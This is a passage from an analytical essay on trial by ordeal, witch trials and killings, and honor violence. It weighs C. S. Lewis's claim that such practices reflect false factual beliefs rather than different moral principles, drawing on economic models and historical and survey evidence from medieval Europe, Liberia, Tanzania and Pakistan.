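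The model also allows for suspects with doubts. Let b be the probability, in the suspect's mind, that the ordeal really is God's judgment. Let q be the share of people who fail because the priest decides that they should. Let F be the cost of failing and D the smaller cost of declining. A guilty suspect expects to lose bF if God is judging and (1 − b)qF if only the priest is. An innocent suspect has nothing to fear from God and expects to lose only (1 − b)qF. The innocent accept and the guilty decline when

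(1 − b)qF < D < bF + (1 − b)qF

The two sides differ only by bF, so only belief can make guilty and innocent suspects choose differently. Suppose the penalty is 10 for failing and 4 for declining. A guilty suspect with a b of 0.5 expects a penalty of at least 5 from the ordeal, so he declines even if the priest passes everyone. With a b of 0.2, he would expect a penalty of only 2 if the priest passed everyone, and would take the chance. To deter him, the priest has to fail more than 25 percent of those who come forward, but if he fails 50 percent or more, innocent suspects will stay away too. When b is 0.1, the priest has to keep the rate between 33 and 44 percent. When b is zero, both limits are 40 percent, so no rate works.

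As belief weakens, the priest has to condemn more innocent people to keep the guilty from choosing the ordeal, and each wrongful conviction may weaken belief further. One court hanged a man for murder after he failed his ordeal, and the supposed victim came home a few weeks later.

Leeson allows that a priest who cooled the iron may have thought God was guiding his hand. But the false belief that matters in Leeson's model is the suspect's, so the model works equally well if the priest knew that hot iron burns everyone alike. A judge with modern beliefs about iron, modern concern for the innocent and no other way to find out the truth might therefore have ordered the same trial.

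### Whether priests arranged the results

The best figures come from Várad in Hungary, now Oradea in Romania, where clerics kept a register of hot iron ordeals between 1208 and 1235. Of 308 cases, 75 ended in a settlement and the accuser withdrew in another 25. In the remaining 208, the suspect went through with the ordeal, and 130 (62.5 percent) passed. For England, *Cold Water and Hot Iron* (Kerr, Forsyth and Plyley 1992) reports 19 usable outcomes in the royal court rolls from 1194 to 1219. Fourteen of the 16 people who underwent the cold water ordeal passed, as did all three who carried hot iron.

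Leeson concludes that priests either did not know how to heat iron or chose not to. Æthelstan's rules gave them an opportunity to keep it cool. Only the priest and the suspect could be in the church while the iron was heating, and nobody could tend the fire once the blessing had begun. The iron lay on the coals until the last prayer, which a priest could prolong while the fire died down. But the same rules required two men from each side to go in and certify the heat. Leeson suggests that the priest could have shown them a different piece of iron, but he cites no priest who admitted to a trick or witness who caught one.

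Suspects may also have passed without any trick. In the BBC's *Trial by ordeal*, a historian explains that the verdict depended on how the burn had healed after three days, not on whether the iron had burned the hand. A pass rate of 62.5 percent is less surprising if the clerics at Várad applied that standard than if they applied the stricter one Howland mentions, by which a blister was enough to convict in at least some cases.

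The English water ordeals are even weaker evidence of rigging. Kerr and colleagues estimated that a lean man has an 80 percent chance of sinking, which counted as passing. At that rate, at least 14 of 16 men would pass about one time in three without rigging, so the English evidence for rigging rests almost entirely on three people tried by hot iron.

The Várad figures also count against the claim that ordeals were accurate. If the sorting worked perfectly, everyone who accepted the ordeal was innocent, and the court protected innocent people poorly, since it convicted 78 of 208, more than a third. If some of the 78 were guilty, the sorting was imperfect. Leeson's model is compatible with either case.

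The model fits English criminal law less well than it fits Frithogar's dispute. In the model, a suspect needs an alternative to the ordeal that is less severe than the punishment for failing it, but Henry II's laws offered no lighter penalty to those who confessed. When local jurors accused a suspect on the king's behalf, he also had no private accuser to settle with. A guilty man might then prefer even a small chance of passing the ordeal to confessing, unless he expected the judges to be lenient or was afraid to lie before God.

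Historians have proposed other purposes for ordeals. Some think they helped a community reach consensus. Neighbors often had a good idea of who had committed a crime, and they could interpret an ambiguous burn accordingly. Others, including Kerr and colleagues, think courts used ordeals to show mercy by letting people off. A third group thinks the ordeal was itself a punishment. Leeson has good replies to this last view. Courts imposed ordeals on suspects before anyone had established their guilt, most of those suspects passed, and burning people would have taken far less effort than days of masses and prayers.

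Leeson has more difficulty ruling out consensus and mercy as explanations, because they also predict high pass rates. Between 1194 and 1208, English judges sent at least 79 of 84 men to cold water and all seven women to hot iron. Leeson points out that women float more easily than men, and infers that judges were choosing ordeals that people would pass. A merciful judge would have done the same, and so might a judge who did not want to throw women into a pool in public. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which suspects were guilty, which the records do not show. Still, the theory that courts wanted to hurt suspects regardless of guilt fits the figures worst.

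### Ordeals in Indian law texts

Wiese, another economist, checked Leeson's model against old Indian law texts in a paper also called *Ordeals*. Indian suspects carried hot iron, drank poison, or stayed under water while a runner fetched an arrow. In the balance ordeal, officials weighed a suspect before and after he declared his innocence, and in most versions he had to become lighter to pass.

Much of what Wiese found fits the idea that ordeals depended on suspects' belief in them. The jurists reserved ordeals mainly for cases without witnesses or documents, surrounded them with ritual, and in some texts excluded atheists. As Wiese remarks, a god could presumably find out the truth about an atheist too, so the exclusion makes more sense if the suspect's own belief mattered. But one of the lists he quotes also bars women, drinkers and gamblers from the holy water ordeal, which suggests that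 jurists were partly sorting people by worthiness.

The texts don't record how many people passed, so Wiese relies on hints, such as a rule that a suspect who dropped the iron from fear but seemed unburned could try again. An anonymous referee objected that rigging an ordeal would have required a conspiracy, because carpenters, goldsmiths and merchants prepared the equipment and many people took part in the open. Wiese replies that officials could still choose an easier ordeal or lengthen a prayer while the iron cooled. Like Leeson's evidence for Europe, this shows that there was an opportunity to manipulate ordeals, but not that anyone used it.

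Many Indian jurists required the accuser to agree to the ordeal and accept punishment if the suspect passed, except in certain cases such as treason. Leeson's model omits this safeguard. When Wiese added the accuser's choice to the model, he found that one side would usually back down and no ordeal would take place. The Sanskrit scholar Richard Lariviere interprets the rule as protection against malicious accusations, which ordeals would otherwise have made easy. Jurists who put the accuser at risk gave some weight to the interests of a falsely accused person, whatever they believed about the balance.

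### The end of ordeals

At the Fourth Lateran Council in 1215, Pope Innocent III and his bishops forbade clergy to bless the water or the iron, but did not forbid lay courts to use them. If courts had valued ordeals for the pain, they could have gone on burning suspects without a priest, but most stopped. Denmark abolished ordeals in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230. Ordeals lasted longer in places such as Hungary and Poland, where priests defied the ban, and the clerics of Várad kept up their register for twenty years after it. Trial by combat, which did not need a priest, survived for centuries although the council condemned it too.

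This is good evidence that ordeals depended on religion, but less clear evidence that people had stopped believing in them. The churchmen's main objections were that the Bible did not authorize ordeals and that demanding a miracle was tempting God. A person could accept both objections and still think that God answered. Innocent complained that lay officials were fining priests who refused to give the blessing, so some officials evidently still wanted it. In many places, the first change may have been that fewer priests would take part. Baldwin also points out that courts were already moving toward inquests and juries, so the council was not the only cause.

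The bishops did not act mainly out of pity for suspects either. The *Fourth Council of Lateran* includes the ban in a list of things that clergy must not do because they involve bloodshed, alongside commanding mercenaries and performing surgery. Pope Honorius III showed concern for suspects more plainly in a letter of 1222. Recent converts in Livonia, on the Baltic, had complained that the Teutonic Knights and other judges were forcing them to carry hot iron and punishing anyone it burned. Honorius called this oppression and ordered it to stop. The converts' complaint does not fit Leeson's model, in which suspects have a real choice about undergoing the ordeal and priests cool the iron for those who accept.

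The emperor Frederick II objected to ordeals on factual grounds and banned them in his Sicilian kingdom. He ridiculed anyone who thought that red-hot iron could turn cold without a cause, and said that suspects floated because of the air in their lungs, not their guilty consciences. He told judges to use ordinary proofs instead. Frederick disagreed with the defenders of ordeals about p, the chance that the method would work, but nothing in his edict suggests that he cared more about suspects than they did.

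In England the ban left judges with prisoners and no way to try them. In 1219 the council governing for the young Henry III told the judges to imprison people strongly suspected of major crimes, but without danger to life or limb. People suspected of lesser crimes were to leave the country if the judges thought them unlikely to do further harm. Those accused of minor crimes could go home if they gave pledges of good behavior. So the council would not hang or maim anyone on suspicion alone, though it was willing to exile people who might be innocent.

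English courts then turned to juries, and much of the Continent turned to judicial torture. Howland calls torture the worst of the old methods of proof because it made conviction practically inevitable. An ordeal hurt a suspect once and gave him a fair chance of going free, whereas a torturer could continue until the suspect confessed. The switch to torture makes it unlikely that growing concern for suspects ended the ordeal. Baldwin explains that when Pope Stephen V condemned the use of hot iron and water in an infanticide case in the 880s, he mistook these ordeals for tortures meant to extract a confession. Four centuries later, courts adopted torture for that purpose.

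England already had juries that made accusations, and these could develop into juries that gave verdicts. On the Continent, lawyers trained in Roman law wanted documents or two witnesses, and where they had neither, a confession was the obvious substitute. This difference doesn't show that the English cared more about suspects than their neighbors did, since the English also used force on suspects. A defendant who refused jury trial faced *peine forte et dure*, harsh treatment in prison that eased as soon as he agreed. The book *Peine Forte et Dure* argues that the practice was meant to make defendants cooperate, not to torture or execute them, though it may have felt like torture to the defendant. Courts in both places wanted a verdict they could defend and were willing to make suspects suffer to get one.

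### Mutilation and oaths

Belief in God's judgment explains why a court convicted a man who floated in the ordeal by water, but not why it then cut off his foot. Henry II's law set that penalty, and *The Assize of Northampton* (1176) added the loss of the right hand "to increase the severity of the law". A modern judge who believed that the ordeal revealed guilt would convict the same man but still refuse to maim him.

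Circumstances account for some of this. Several English counties had no jail, and Henry ordered officials to build jails only to hold people awaiting trial, so long prison sentences were not practical. Most criminals also escaped. The legal historian Maitland, whom Howland quotes, described punishment in the early thirteenth century as "a rare event". A ruler who catches few thieves may think he has to punish them severely enough to frighten the rest.

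But shortage did not make mutilation necessary. Leeson notes that English criminal penalties before the eleventh century were financial, and the earlier kings are unlikely to have had more jails or better policing. Henry and his barons chose harsher penalties over the milder system their predecessors had used. They seem to have cared little about the harm to a convicted thief compared with the hope of deterring others. It is harder to say how far modern courts differ, since a long prison sentence also does great harm, and some prisoners might rather lose a foot than spend twenty years in prison.

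The rules about oaths raise a different problem because they treated free and unfree people unequally. A suspect whose oath the court accepted could often avoid the ordeal. In 585, when Queen Fredegund's enemies doubted that her son was the late king's, she settled the matter by swearing that he was, together with three bishops and three hundred nobles. Courts refused oaths from perjurers, foreigners and people with bad reputations, and also from the unfree, who made up much of the population. A free man might therefore avoid the ordeal by swearing, while an unfree man facing the same accusation and evidence had to carry the iron.

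The reason for barring perjurers from swearing oaths is a sensible factual belief. There may be a similar reason for barring the unfree, because a lord could pressure his dependents to swear falsely and they had little property to lose if a court fined them for perjury. But a court could have asked whether this applied to a particular man and his lord. A rule that excludes every unfree person, however honest, looks more like a judgment of rank. A court could in principle distrust someone's word without discounting his interests. In practice, the unfree bore more of the risk of burns and wrongful conviction, and the free men who made the rules accepted that. No belief about God requires the exclusion, since a god who can judge an unfree man by water could presumably also punish him for a false oath.

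### Sassywood in Liberia

Some Liberians still use ordeals, although the country has a constitution, a Supreme Court and statutes modeled largely on American law. The best known is sassywood, in which the suspect drinks an extract of the sasswood tree's poisonous bark. Believers hold that a spirit enters with the drink and searches the heart. They take vomiting the poison as a sign of innocence and collapse or death as a sign of guilt. Liberians also use the word "sassywood" for ordeals with hot oil or a heated machete.

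*Sassywood* (Leeson and Coyne 2012) applies the earlier model to these trials and compares them to lie detectors, which can also scare off guilty people who believe they work. The evidence of manipulation is better than for medieval Europe, because observers reported that specialists could weaken the poison or add something to make the suspect vomit. One nineteenth-century writer thought they did so "as interest or inclination may lead", which is as consistent with bribery as with justice.

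Leeson and Coyne attribute sassywood's survival mainly to the poor state of Liberia's courts. The country had only 20 circuit courts, and five had effectively stopped working by 2005. Twelve of the 350 magistrates had legal training. The average villager needed three and a half hours to reach a formal court, where the judge might well expect a bribe. The courts still struggle. Gebro (2026) reports in *Liberia* that the European Union spent $16 million to help rape victims get justice, and that the courts convicted two rapists in six years.

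In 2005, Peter Yah, a 22-year-old student, was accused of stealing $10. Dawn's *Trial by ordeal in Liberia* (2005) reports that the authorities detained him and his brother but lacked the evidence to prosecute. A court that followed Azo would have ended the matter there. Their accuser instead demanded an ordeal, and Yah burned his hand in a pot of hot oil. The accuser may have cared about the truth, but he would not let doubt count in Yah's favor.

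Prohibition has not ended trial by ordeal in Liberia. Compton (2015) cites a 1940 Supreme Court ruling that all trials by ordeal were unconstitutional, and in 2008 the Ministry of Internal Affairs announced that it would no longer permit them. Yet in its 2024 report, the country's human rights commission included ordeals among the practices it called "rampant" (quoted in Ritual Killing in Africa, *Liberia Human Rights report condemns continuation of female genital mutilation*). The state does punish some related violence. In September 2026 a court sentenced two people to 30 years in prison for murdering a woman accused of witchcraft (Toe, 2026, *Liberia*).

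Liberians who defend sassywood and those who reject it often both want trials to be fair. Defenders say that a tree cannot lie, meaning that nobody can bribe it. One skeptic told researchers that sassywood was neither transparent nor fair and compared it to "fake magic". He denied that it works, but he judged it by a standard of fairness that its defenders say it meets.

The Library of Congress (2011) attributes the survival of ordeals both to belief in their divine power and to the lack of accessible courts, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. Distance from a court does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people also paid for ordeals in the capital. Leeson and Coyne cite a 2007 estimate that a specialist could earn up to 2,000 Liberian dollars for a trial there, about three times the maximum in the countryside. Prices are higher in a city, but people who paid that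 much to avoid a nearby court must have done so because they trusted the ordeal or distrusted the judges.

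## Killing witches

Ordeals depended on a false belief about how to detect a crime, whereas witch trials depended on a false belief that the crime was possible. In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis (1952) used witch trials to argue that people exaggerate the moral differences between periods because they confuse beliefs about facts with moral principles. When a man reminded him that the English were putting witches to death three hundred years earlier, Lewis replied that people no longer execute witches because they no longer believe in them. If they really thought that some of their neighbors had sold themselves to the Devil and were using the powers he gave them to kill people, drive them mad or bring bad weather, they would surely agree that these traitors deserved death if anyone did. Lewis compared the change to a man putting away his mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice in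 the house, which nobody would call humane. He granted that ceasing to believe in witches may be a great advance in knowledge, but saw "no moral advance in not executing them" once the belief had gone.

In the model, p is the chance that killing the suspect will prevent the harm that witches do, w is the weight of that harm, and c is the weight of the harm done by killing her. For someone who doesn't believe in witchcraft, p is zero, so p × w can't exceed c. Lewis is right that losing the belief is enough to explain why executions stopped. But they would have stopped even if people had also come to care ten times as much about the suspect, or a tenth as much. The loss of belief therefore can't support Lewis's stronger claim that there is "no difference of moral principle" between the periods.

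To test the stronger claim, one would have to make modern people believe in witches again and see what they did. Britain still hanged murderers when Lewis was writing. Parliament ended hanging for murder in the 1960s without any change in the belief that murderers exist, so a British court that somehow proved a murder by magic would now presumably send the witch to prison. Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* suggests a reply on Lewis's behalf. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, though Americans have continued to spy for foreign powers, and Gwern attributes the lack of executions to the country's safety rather than to greater mercy. Britain may likewise have given up hanging because prisons hold murderers well enough, and it might bring hanging back for a witch who could kill from her cell.

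### Critics who believed in the Devil

The quantity p combines several beliefs. A judge who expects an execution to prevent harm must believe that witchcraft works, that this particular woman practiced it, and that the harm will stop when she is dead. Early modern critics of the trials differed in which of these beliefs they challenged.

The physician Johann Weyer attacked the belief that witchcraft works in *De praestigiis daemonum*, published in Basel in 1563. According to *Johann Weyer (1515-1588)*, he held that the crime was literally impossible and that anyone who confessed to it was probably mentally disturbed. He still believed in the Devil, and *Witchcraft and the Occult, 1400-1700* points out that he gave the Devil more power than the witch-burners did. This helped his case, because a Devil who can raise storms by himself does not need an old woman's help and can easily trick her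 into thinking that she raised them, so burning her would prevent nothing.

Weyer also objected to the penalty. A medical bibliography's entry on *De praestigiis daemonum* credits him with arguing that these women deserved humane treatment instead of torture and punishment. But he thought so because he believed they were ill and harmless. He wanted the authorities to punish poisoners and learned magicians who knowingly dealt with demons. Weyer is thus close to the case Lewis imagined, a man who shared his opponents' view of what criminals deserve but disagreed about who was a criminal. Hoorens, in *Why did Johann Weyer write De praestigiis daemonum?*, argues that he wrote the book at least as much to criticize the Catholic Church as to defend the accused, so it is not simple evidence of unusual pity.

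Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit, fits Lewis's account less well. In *Cautio Criminalis*, published anonymously in 1631, Spee granted that witches existed but argued that the courts could not identify them, because almost anyone would confess under torture and name others, whom the courts would then torture. Suppose 10 of 100 suspects are witches, and torture makes all 10 confess, along with 81 of the 90 innocent suspects. Only 10 of the 91 confessions are true, so a suspect who confesses has an 11 percent chance of being a witch, barely more than the 10 percent chance before the torture.

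A judge who trusts confessions will put p near 1 and burn her if w is greater than c, while a judge who accepts Spee's reasoning will put p at about 0.11 and burn her only if w is more than nine times c. These judges disagree about a fact, though the fact is about torture, not witchcraft. But Spee also thought it better to let many guilty people escape than to condemn one innocent person, and he cited the parable of the farmer who leaves the weeds standing to avoid pulling up the wheat. This is a judgment of weight, and someone who believed in witches as firmly as any prosecutor could share it.

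The prosecutors had an answer to this. *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual that the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1487, described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy against all of Christian society. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2024) explains that such manuals told judges that the danger justified hearsay evidence and indefinite detention, which ordinary procedure forbade. A judge who believed in the conspiracy would think that more lives and souls were at risk, so he would have a very high w and might accept many wrongful convictions, even if he valued each life as Spee did. The same belief could therefore produce both the charge and the unfair trial, so Spee's disagreement with the judges doesn't by itself prove that they cared less about the innocent. It does show that believing in witches didn't require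 anyone to support burning the people whom the courts called witches.

### A billion believers

Belief in witchcraft is still common, though Lewis wrote as though it had died out. *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman 2022) uses surveys from 2008 to 2017 that asked more than 140,000 people in 95 countries whether they believed in the evil eye or in people who can harm others with curses or spells. Over 40 percent said yes, with national figures from 9 percent in Sweden to 90 percent in Tunisia. These figures imply nearly a billion adult believers in the surveyed countries, which did not include China or India. The 40 percent may include people who meant only that envious looks bring bad luck, but it probably leaves out others who were too embarrassed to admit their belief.

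Nobody has a reliable count of killings, because many go unreported. Follett writes in a newspaper column that thousands of people are killed each year. If the number were 10,000, all in Gershman's 95 countries, that would be one killing a year for every 100,000 believers. The column also cites an estimate that vigilantes in Tanzania were killing about 80 people a month in 2017, though this may include people killed as thieves.

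The gap between belief in witchcraft and the killing of accused witches is widest in countries with working courts. According to Gershman's figures, reported in Newsweek, more than 60 percent of people in Latvia and 80 percent in Tanzania believe in witchcraft. Nothing like Tanzania's killings is known from Latvia. Lewis thought the executions ended because people stopped believing in witches, but most Latvians believe in witchcraft and Latvia has no such executions.

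Lewis could answer that people who believe in witches will want a woman dead only if they also think that she in particular is a witch. Almost everyone believes in murderers, yet very few people ever kill one, since they don't know of any or they leave the matter to the police. But it is also common to suspect a particular person of witchcraft. In *Dementia Awareness Challenges in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a survey of about 1,100 people in Ghana, most of them school students, 48 percent said they had been in contact with someone who allegedly practiced witchcraft, and few of them can have helped to kill that person.

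A better answer is that many believers don't have Lewis's kind of witch in mind. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* cautions that the association with Devil worship comes from Christian Europe. People in Mauritius mostly regard witchcraft as harmful, but they also think its practitioners heal the sick and bring good fortune. A believer who fears a spell on his business has a much smaller w than one who fears for his children's lives, so he may leave the witch alone for reasons that fit the model.

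Countries are also hard to compare because, in Gershman's data, belief in witchcraft is more common where courts, police and governments are weak, even among countries with similar incomes. Belief is about 9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an index of the rule of law. A high rate of killing in a country with weak institutions could therefore come from more widespread fear of witches or from weaker police protection for people whose neighbors accuse them.

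### When the churches began to prosecute

Medieval Europeans believed in witches but held very few witch trials. Leeson and Russ (2017) note in *Witch Trials* that the belief was common among ordinary people, and that in 1258 Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule to prevent prosecutions. Three centuries later, authorities across much of Europe were hunting witches enthusiastically. Between about 1520 and 1700, they tried at least 80,000 people and executed around half.

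Leeson and Russ think that Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers. Villagers had long wanted someone to rid them of witches, and a church that did so could show its power to protect them from Satan. Where the Catholic Church had no serious rival, as in Spain and Italy, it had little need to advertise this power. To test this explanation, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, and used 424 battles from Europe's religious wars as a measure of competition. In the simplest comparison, each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people on trial. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of Europe, the increase was 3 percent. Battles in the following two decades did not predict trials, which makes it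 less likely that trials were causing the conflict.

In 1628 the Protestants of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches, because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were already "beginning to uproot this weed". The people of Wertheim may not have changed their minds about witches that year, but their neighbors' prosecutions had changed what the count stood to gain by acting.

Still, the theory fits some countries badly. Switzerland, with a population of about a million, had only four of the battles but tried 9,796 people for witchcraft. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. In the simplest comparison, battles account for about 6 percent of the variation in trials. Battles are also a poor measure of competition for converts, since armies bring hunger, disease and fear as well as their religion.

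The timing is consistent with belief also being a cause. Scholars at the University of Paris declared witchcraft real in 1398, and Pope Innocent VIII authorized action against witches in 1484, a generation before Luther. A VoxEU article about this research suggests that competition influenced even the churches' belief in witches. Competition with Protestants can't explain those early decisions, though earlier heretical movements might. Common people had believed in witches all along, but theologians and judges, who had the power to hold trials, changed their beliefs later. They did so before the great wave of trials, which supports Lewis on this point.

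Doten-Snitker and colleagues studied that new belief in 553 Central European cities. A city was more likely to hold its first trial when printers had recently issued more editions of *Malleus Maleficarum* and when nearby cities had held trials. An increase of one standard deviation in recent editions was associated with about 30 percent higher odds of a first trial. But cities close to the printers were no more likely to start holding trials than distant ones. The count of recent editions is also the same for every city in a given year, so its link to first trials might partly reflect something else that was spreading trials across the region. And because the manual gave judges a procedure as well as a theory, even a firm link would not show whether the procedure or the theory mattered more.

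### Rain and murder in Tanzania

In western Tanzania, where the Sukuma people live, relatives rather than courts do most of the killing of accused witches. The government counted 3,072 such killings there between 1970 and 1988. In *Poverty and Witch Killing*, Miguel (2005) investigated whether they follow hardship. Because poor and richer villages differ in too many other ways, he compared each village with itself in different years. He used droughts and floods as the source of hardship because villagers cannot cause them.

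His team interviewed village councils in Meatu, a poor farming district, and used data from 67 villages for the years 1992 to 2002. The councils recalled 65 witch murders and 68 other murders. Villages had a drought or flood about once every six years, and incomes were about a quarter lower in those years. Villages also averaged 0.085 more witch murders in those years, roughly doubling the normal rate. Other murders did not increase, so a general breakdown of order is an unlikely explanation.

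Ninety-six percent of the victims were women, and their average age was 58. Most lived with relatives, and 69 percent came from households with fewer goods, such as radios and bicycles, than usual for the village. About three-quarters of the murders happened between February and July, when food from the last harvest has run low and the next harvest is not yet fully in.

If people killed witches purely to stop the harm they blamed on them, murders should increase when that harm does. In a later survey in the district, 95 percent of respondents said that people accused of witchcraft were commonly suspected of causing a death, and 36 percent mentioned illness. Only 5 percent mentioned drought, and nobody mentioned floods. Yet epidemics, which did not lower incomes, brought no increase in witch murders, even though in the model they should raise p by giving the village more deaths to blame on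 someone. Droughts and floods did bring an increase. In the model, a ruined harvest lowers c, because an old woman who eats but earns little becomes a heavier burden on her family.

This reading leaves out the possibility that villagers regard a cholera outbreak that strikes everyone as an ordinary disease, but suspect witchcraft when one child in one household dies. Hungry children die more easily, so a drought could lead to murder by causing the kind of deaths that people blame on witches. In that case, belief in witchcraft would explain more of the killings than Miguel's comparison suggests. Miguel could not explain why the evidence from epidemics and the survey answers conflicted. The main result is also somewhat fragile. When he allowed for changes that affected the whole district in the same year, the increase fell from 0.085 to 0.056 and could have arisen by chance.

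Families were not killing to avoid immediate starvation either. Maize was cheap enough for even the poorest households, and many of the murders happened in June and July, when new food was already arriving. Miguel thinks it more likely that a fall in income makes families less willing to support a dependent, and that believing she is a witch helps them justify her death to themselves and their neighbors. Something similar may have happened in the Congolese mining town of Mbuji-Mayi. According to a report he quotes, several hundred children accused of witchcraft ended up on the street there after diamond prices suddenly fell.

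Hardship seems to cause these murders mainly where people already believe in witchcraft, though, and so have a reason to suspect old women. In Meatu, the rise in killings during bad years was concentrated in villages where more people followed traditional religions. Much of Tanzania is poor and prone to drought, but two-thirds of the country's reported witch killings took place in the Sukuma regions, which had 12 percent of the population.

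Scarcity also doesn't explain why families chose old women over old men, who were about as numerous and also needed food. Old men sat on village councils, which gave their households some influence, while wives had usually moved in from other villages and had no brothers or childhood friends nearby. A family that killed an old man would lose more and run a greater risk of revenge. These are differences in incentives, but they may also have led people to care less about old women. We can't tell from the murders alone.

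Even in Meatu, a village went about eleven years between witch murders. Some families and neighbors drove the suspect out instead. WMC Women Under Siege reports that in 2015 a group of men in northwest Tanzania dragged a woman, called Francine Mirondo in the article, from her hut and beat her. They burned her house, destroyed her crops, gave her 24 hours to leave and told her that sparing her life was mercy. If she could kill by magic, they were sending the danger to another village. They may have cared little about the people there, or been too unsure of her guilt to kill her.

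### Protection and cruelty

False belief was nearly a necessary condition for these killings. Without it, a German court would have had no charge to bring, and a Sukuma family would have had no excuse that its neighbors accepted. Lewis's argument is strong on this point. But people in many places and periods held the belief without such killings, so it can't account for their timing or number. Explaining those requires looking at what officials gained by prosecuting, what a dependent cost her family, and whether anyone protected the accused.

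South Africa offers a rough test of whether changed circumstances can reduce witch killings without a change in belief. Killings in its Northern Province fell sharply after the government introduced an old-age pension in the early 1990s, which turned many grandmothers from a burden into a source of income. The pension gave people no reason to stop believing in witches. However, apartheid ended in the same years, so Miguel is rightly cautious about attributing the fall to the pension.

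Legal protection raises c for the killer. Tanzanian police arrested 1,622 people in connection with witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s, and the courts convicted seven, so a Sukuma man who killed his aunt had little to fear from the law. But the belief in witches partly caused this lack of protection. Witnesses were often relatives who had taken part, and officials who pursued the killers seemed to be siding with witches. When President Mwinyi spoke in the district in 1987, he told the villagers that they were killing "innocent women, some of them your own mothers", and asked how these women had suddenly become witches. He appealed to a value his audience already held and disputed their facts, without saying that witches deserved a trial.

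Belief explains much less about how the accused were killed. English courts hanged witches, while courts in Germany and Switzerland burned many of theirs, though hanging would have ended the danger just as well. Leeson and Russ describe executions that drew hundreds or thousands of spectators. At one in Switzerland, a priest heard the women call out to Jesus from the flames. After an execution at Wittenberg in 1540, a woodcut showed the public the victims' torn limbs. The authorities may have hoped to frighten other witches, but that would not explain why a church seeking converts would want to be associated with the executions. If Leeson and Russ are right that burnings were a form of advertising, the churches expected them to impress the crowd. A church that burned a woman in a Latvian town square today would horrify most onlookers, including many who believe in curses.

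## Honor killing and the culture of honor

A family that kills a daughter for meeting a man in secret may have all the facts right. She may have met him, the neighbors may despise the family for it, and her sisters may find it harder to marry. Correcting false beliefs would have removed the reason for an ordeal or a witch trial, but it would leave the reason for many honor killings in place. The two main remaining explanations are that families kill because of how other people will treat them if they don't, or that they care about honor and female chastity for their own sake.

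Honor here is a standing in other people's eyes that a person or family can lose. In a *culture of honor*, men must answer insults and threats with force or lose that standing. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, sort the resulting violence by its target. In a feud, a family attacks outsiders who wronged it, and the outsiders retaliate. In an *honor killing*, a family or clan kills one of its own members, almost always a woman, because it believes her sexual conduct has shamed it. In a duel, two men fight under agreed rules, usually after an insult. These practices may have different causes, so evidence about how men respond to insults doesn't automatically apply to honor killings.

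### How many honor killings there are

Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of honor killings. Hürriyet Daily News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025* reports a UN estimate that partners and relatives killed more than 47,000 women and girls that year, but the estimate covers all motives. UNODC and UN Women, the agencies behind such estimates, can track trends only in Europe and the Americas, whereas most documented honor killings occur in the Middle East and South Asia.

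Organizations report different numbers of honor killings in Pakistan. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, an independent monitor, reported 405 in 2024, according to Dawn's *Rising militancy, democratic backsliding headline HRCP’s human rights report*. For 2025, the commission cites police figures of at least 470, or about two per million people, according to IANS's *Deeply entrenched patriarchal mindset fuels 'honour killings' in Pakistan* (2026), which takes the number from the Guardian. However, Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Pakistan* (2026) quotes the commission's count of at least 268 for January to May 2025 alone, a pace that would give about 640 for the year. Only 155 of those 268 victims were women, because such counts also include men, such as alleged lovers.

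Newspapers seem to miss most cases. IANS's *Pakistan records over 3,000 gender-based violence cases in six months of 2026* (2026) describes a count, based on press reports, of 132 honor killings in Pakistan in the first half of the year. By 20 June, rights groups had counted 112 female victims in the province of Sindh alone, although Sindh had accounted for only about a quarter of the national total in 2025.

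Police records also have gaps. In the district of Swat, a local organization has counted 201 victims since 2018, while the police have counted 117, according to IANS's *201 honour killings in Pakistan's Swat since 2018* (2026). The police recorded fewer than half as many women as the organization did but more men (32 compared with 21), so each list must include victims missing from the other. Some families disguise a killing as suicide. In other cases, relatives settle with the accused or withhold evidence, which is easy when the victim and the killer belong to the same family.

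### A reputation for fighting back

Suppose a herder lives a day's ride from the nearest police. A thief who comes for his cattle gains 4 if the herder gives in and loses 6 if the herder fights. The thief breaks even if he thinks the chance of a fight is 40 percent, so the herder is safe if he can convince the thief that the chance is higher.

Thrasher and Handfield borrow the next step from a 1982 model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson of why a firm would start a costly price war to scare off competitors. Most herders are weak, meaning that a fight would harm them more than losing the cattle. A few are tough and would fight anyway, and thieves can't tell which are which. A weak herder who gives in once reveals his weakness and can expect a challenge at every later opportunity. If a fight does him 10 units of harm and each theft he prevents saves him 5, fighting leaves him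 better off once it prevents three later thefts. Weak herders will therefore fight much as tough ones do until few future thefts remain to deter. As a result, an observer who sees a man avenge a stolen cow can't tell whether he values revenge or wants to deter the next thief.

The model explains some puzzling features of feuds. The two sides take turns because only the family that suffered the last blow needs to prove its honor. Nearly every family in good standing looks honorable, because those that could not keep up the violence have left or fallen into shame. Families can lose honor but seldom win it back, which may be why medieval Icelanders thought that men of their own day never quite matched their great-grandfathers.

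A whole family benefits from its reputation, but one man has to risk his life to defend it, so relatives and neighbors shame men who hold back. Among the Pathan hill tribes, everyone has a duty to ostracize a man who breaks the honor code, and he can hardly function in tribal society afterward. Ethnographers report that men sometimes take revenge reluctantly, because they expect disgrace if they don't. Such men are responding to an incentive, though the people who would disgrace them may still value revenge for its own sake.

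People who did not grow up with such a code can adopt one quickly when they need it. As American prisons expanded in the twentieth century, inmates could no longer rely on knowing one another, and gangs took over protecting them and guaranteeing their debts. New prisoners face small assaults meant to test whether they will hit back. The original conditions still exist among herders in places such as South Sudan, where the peace organization PAX (2026) reports that cattle raids have recently increased and revenge killings have escalated around remote cattle camps.

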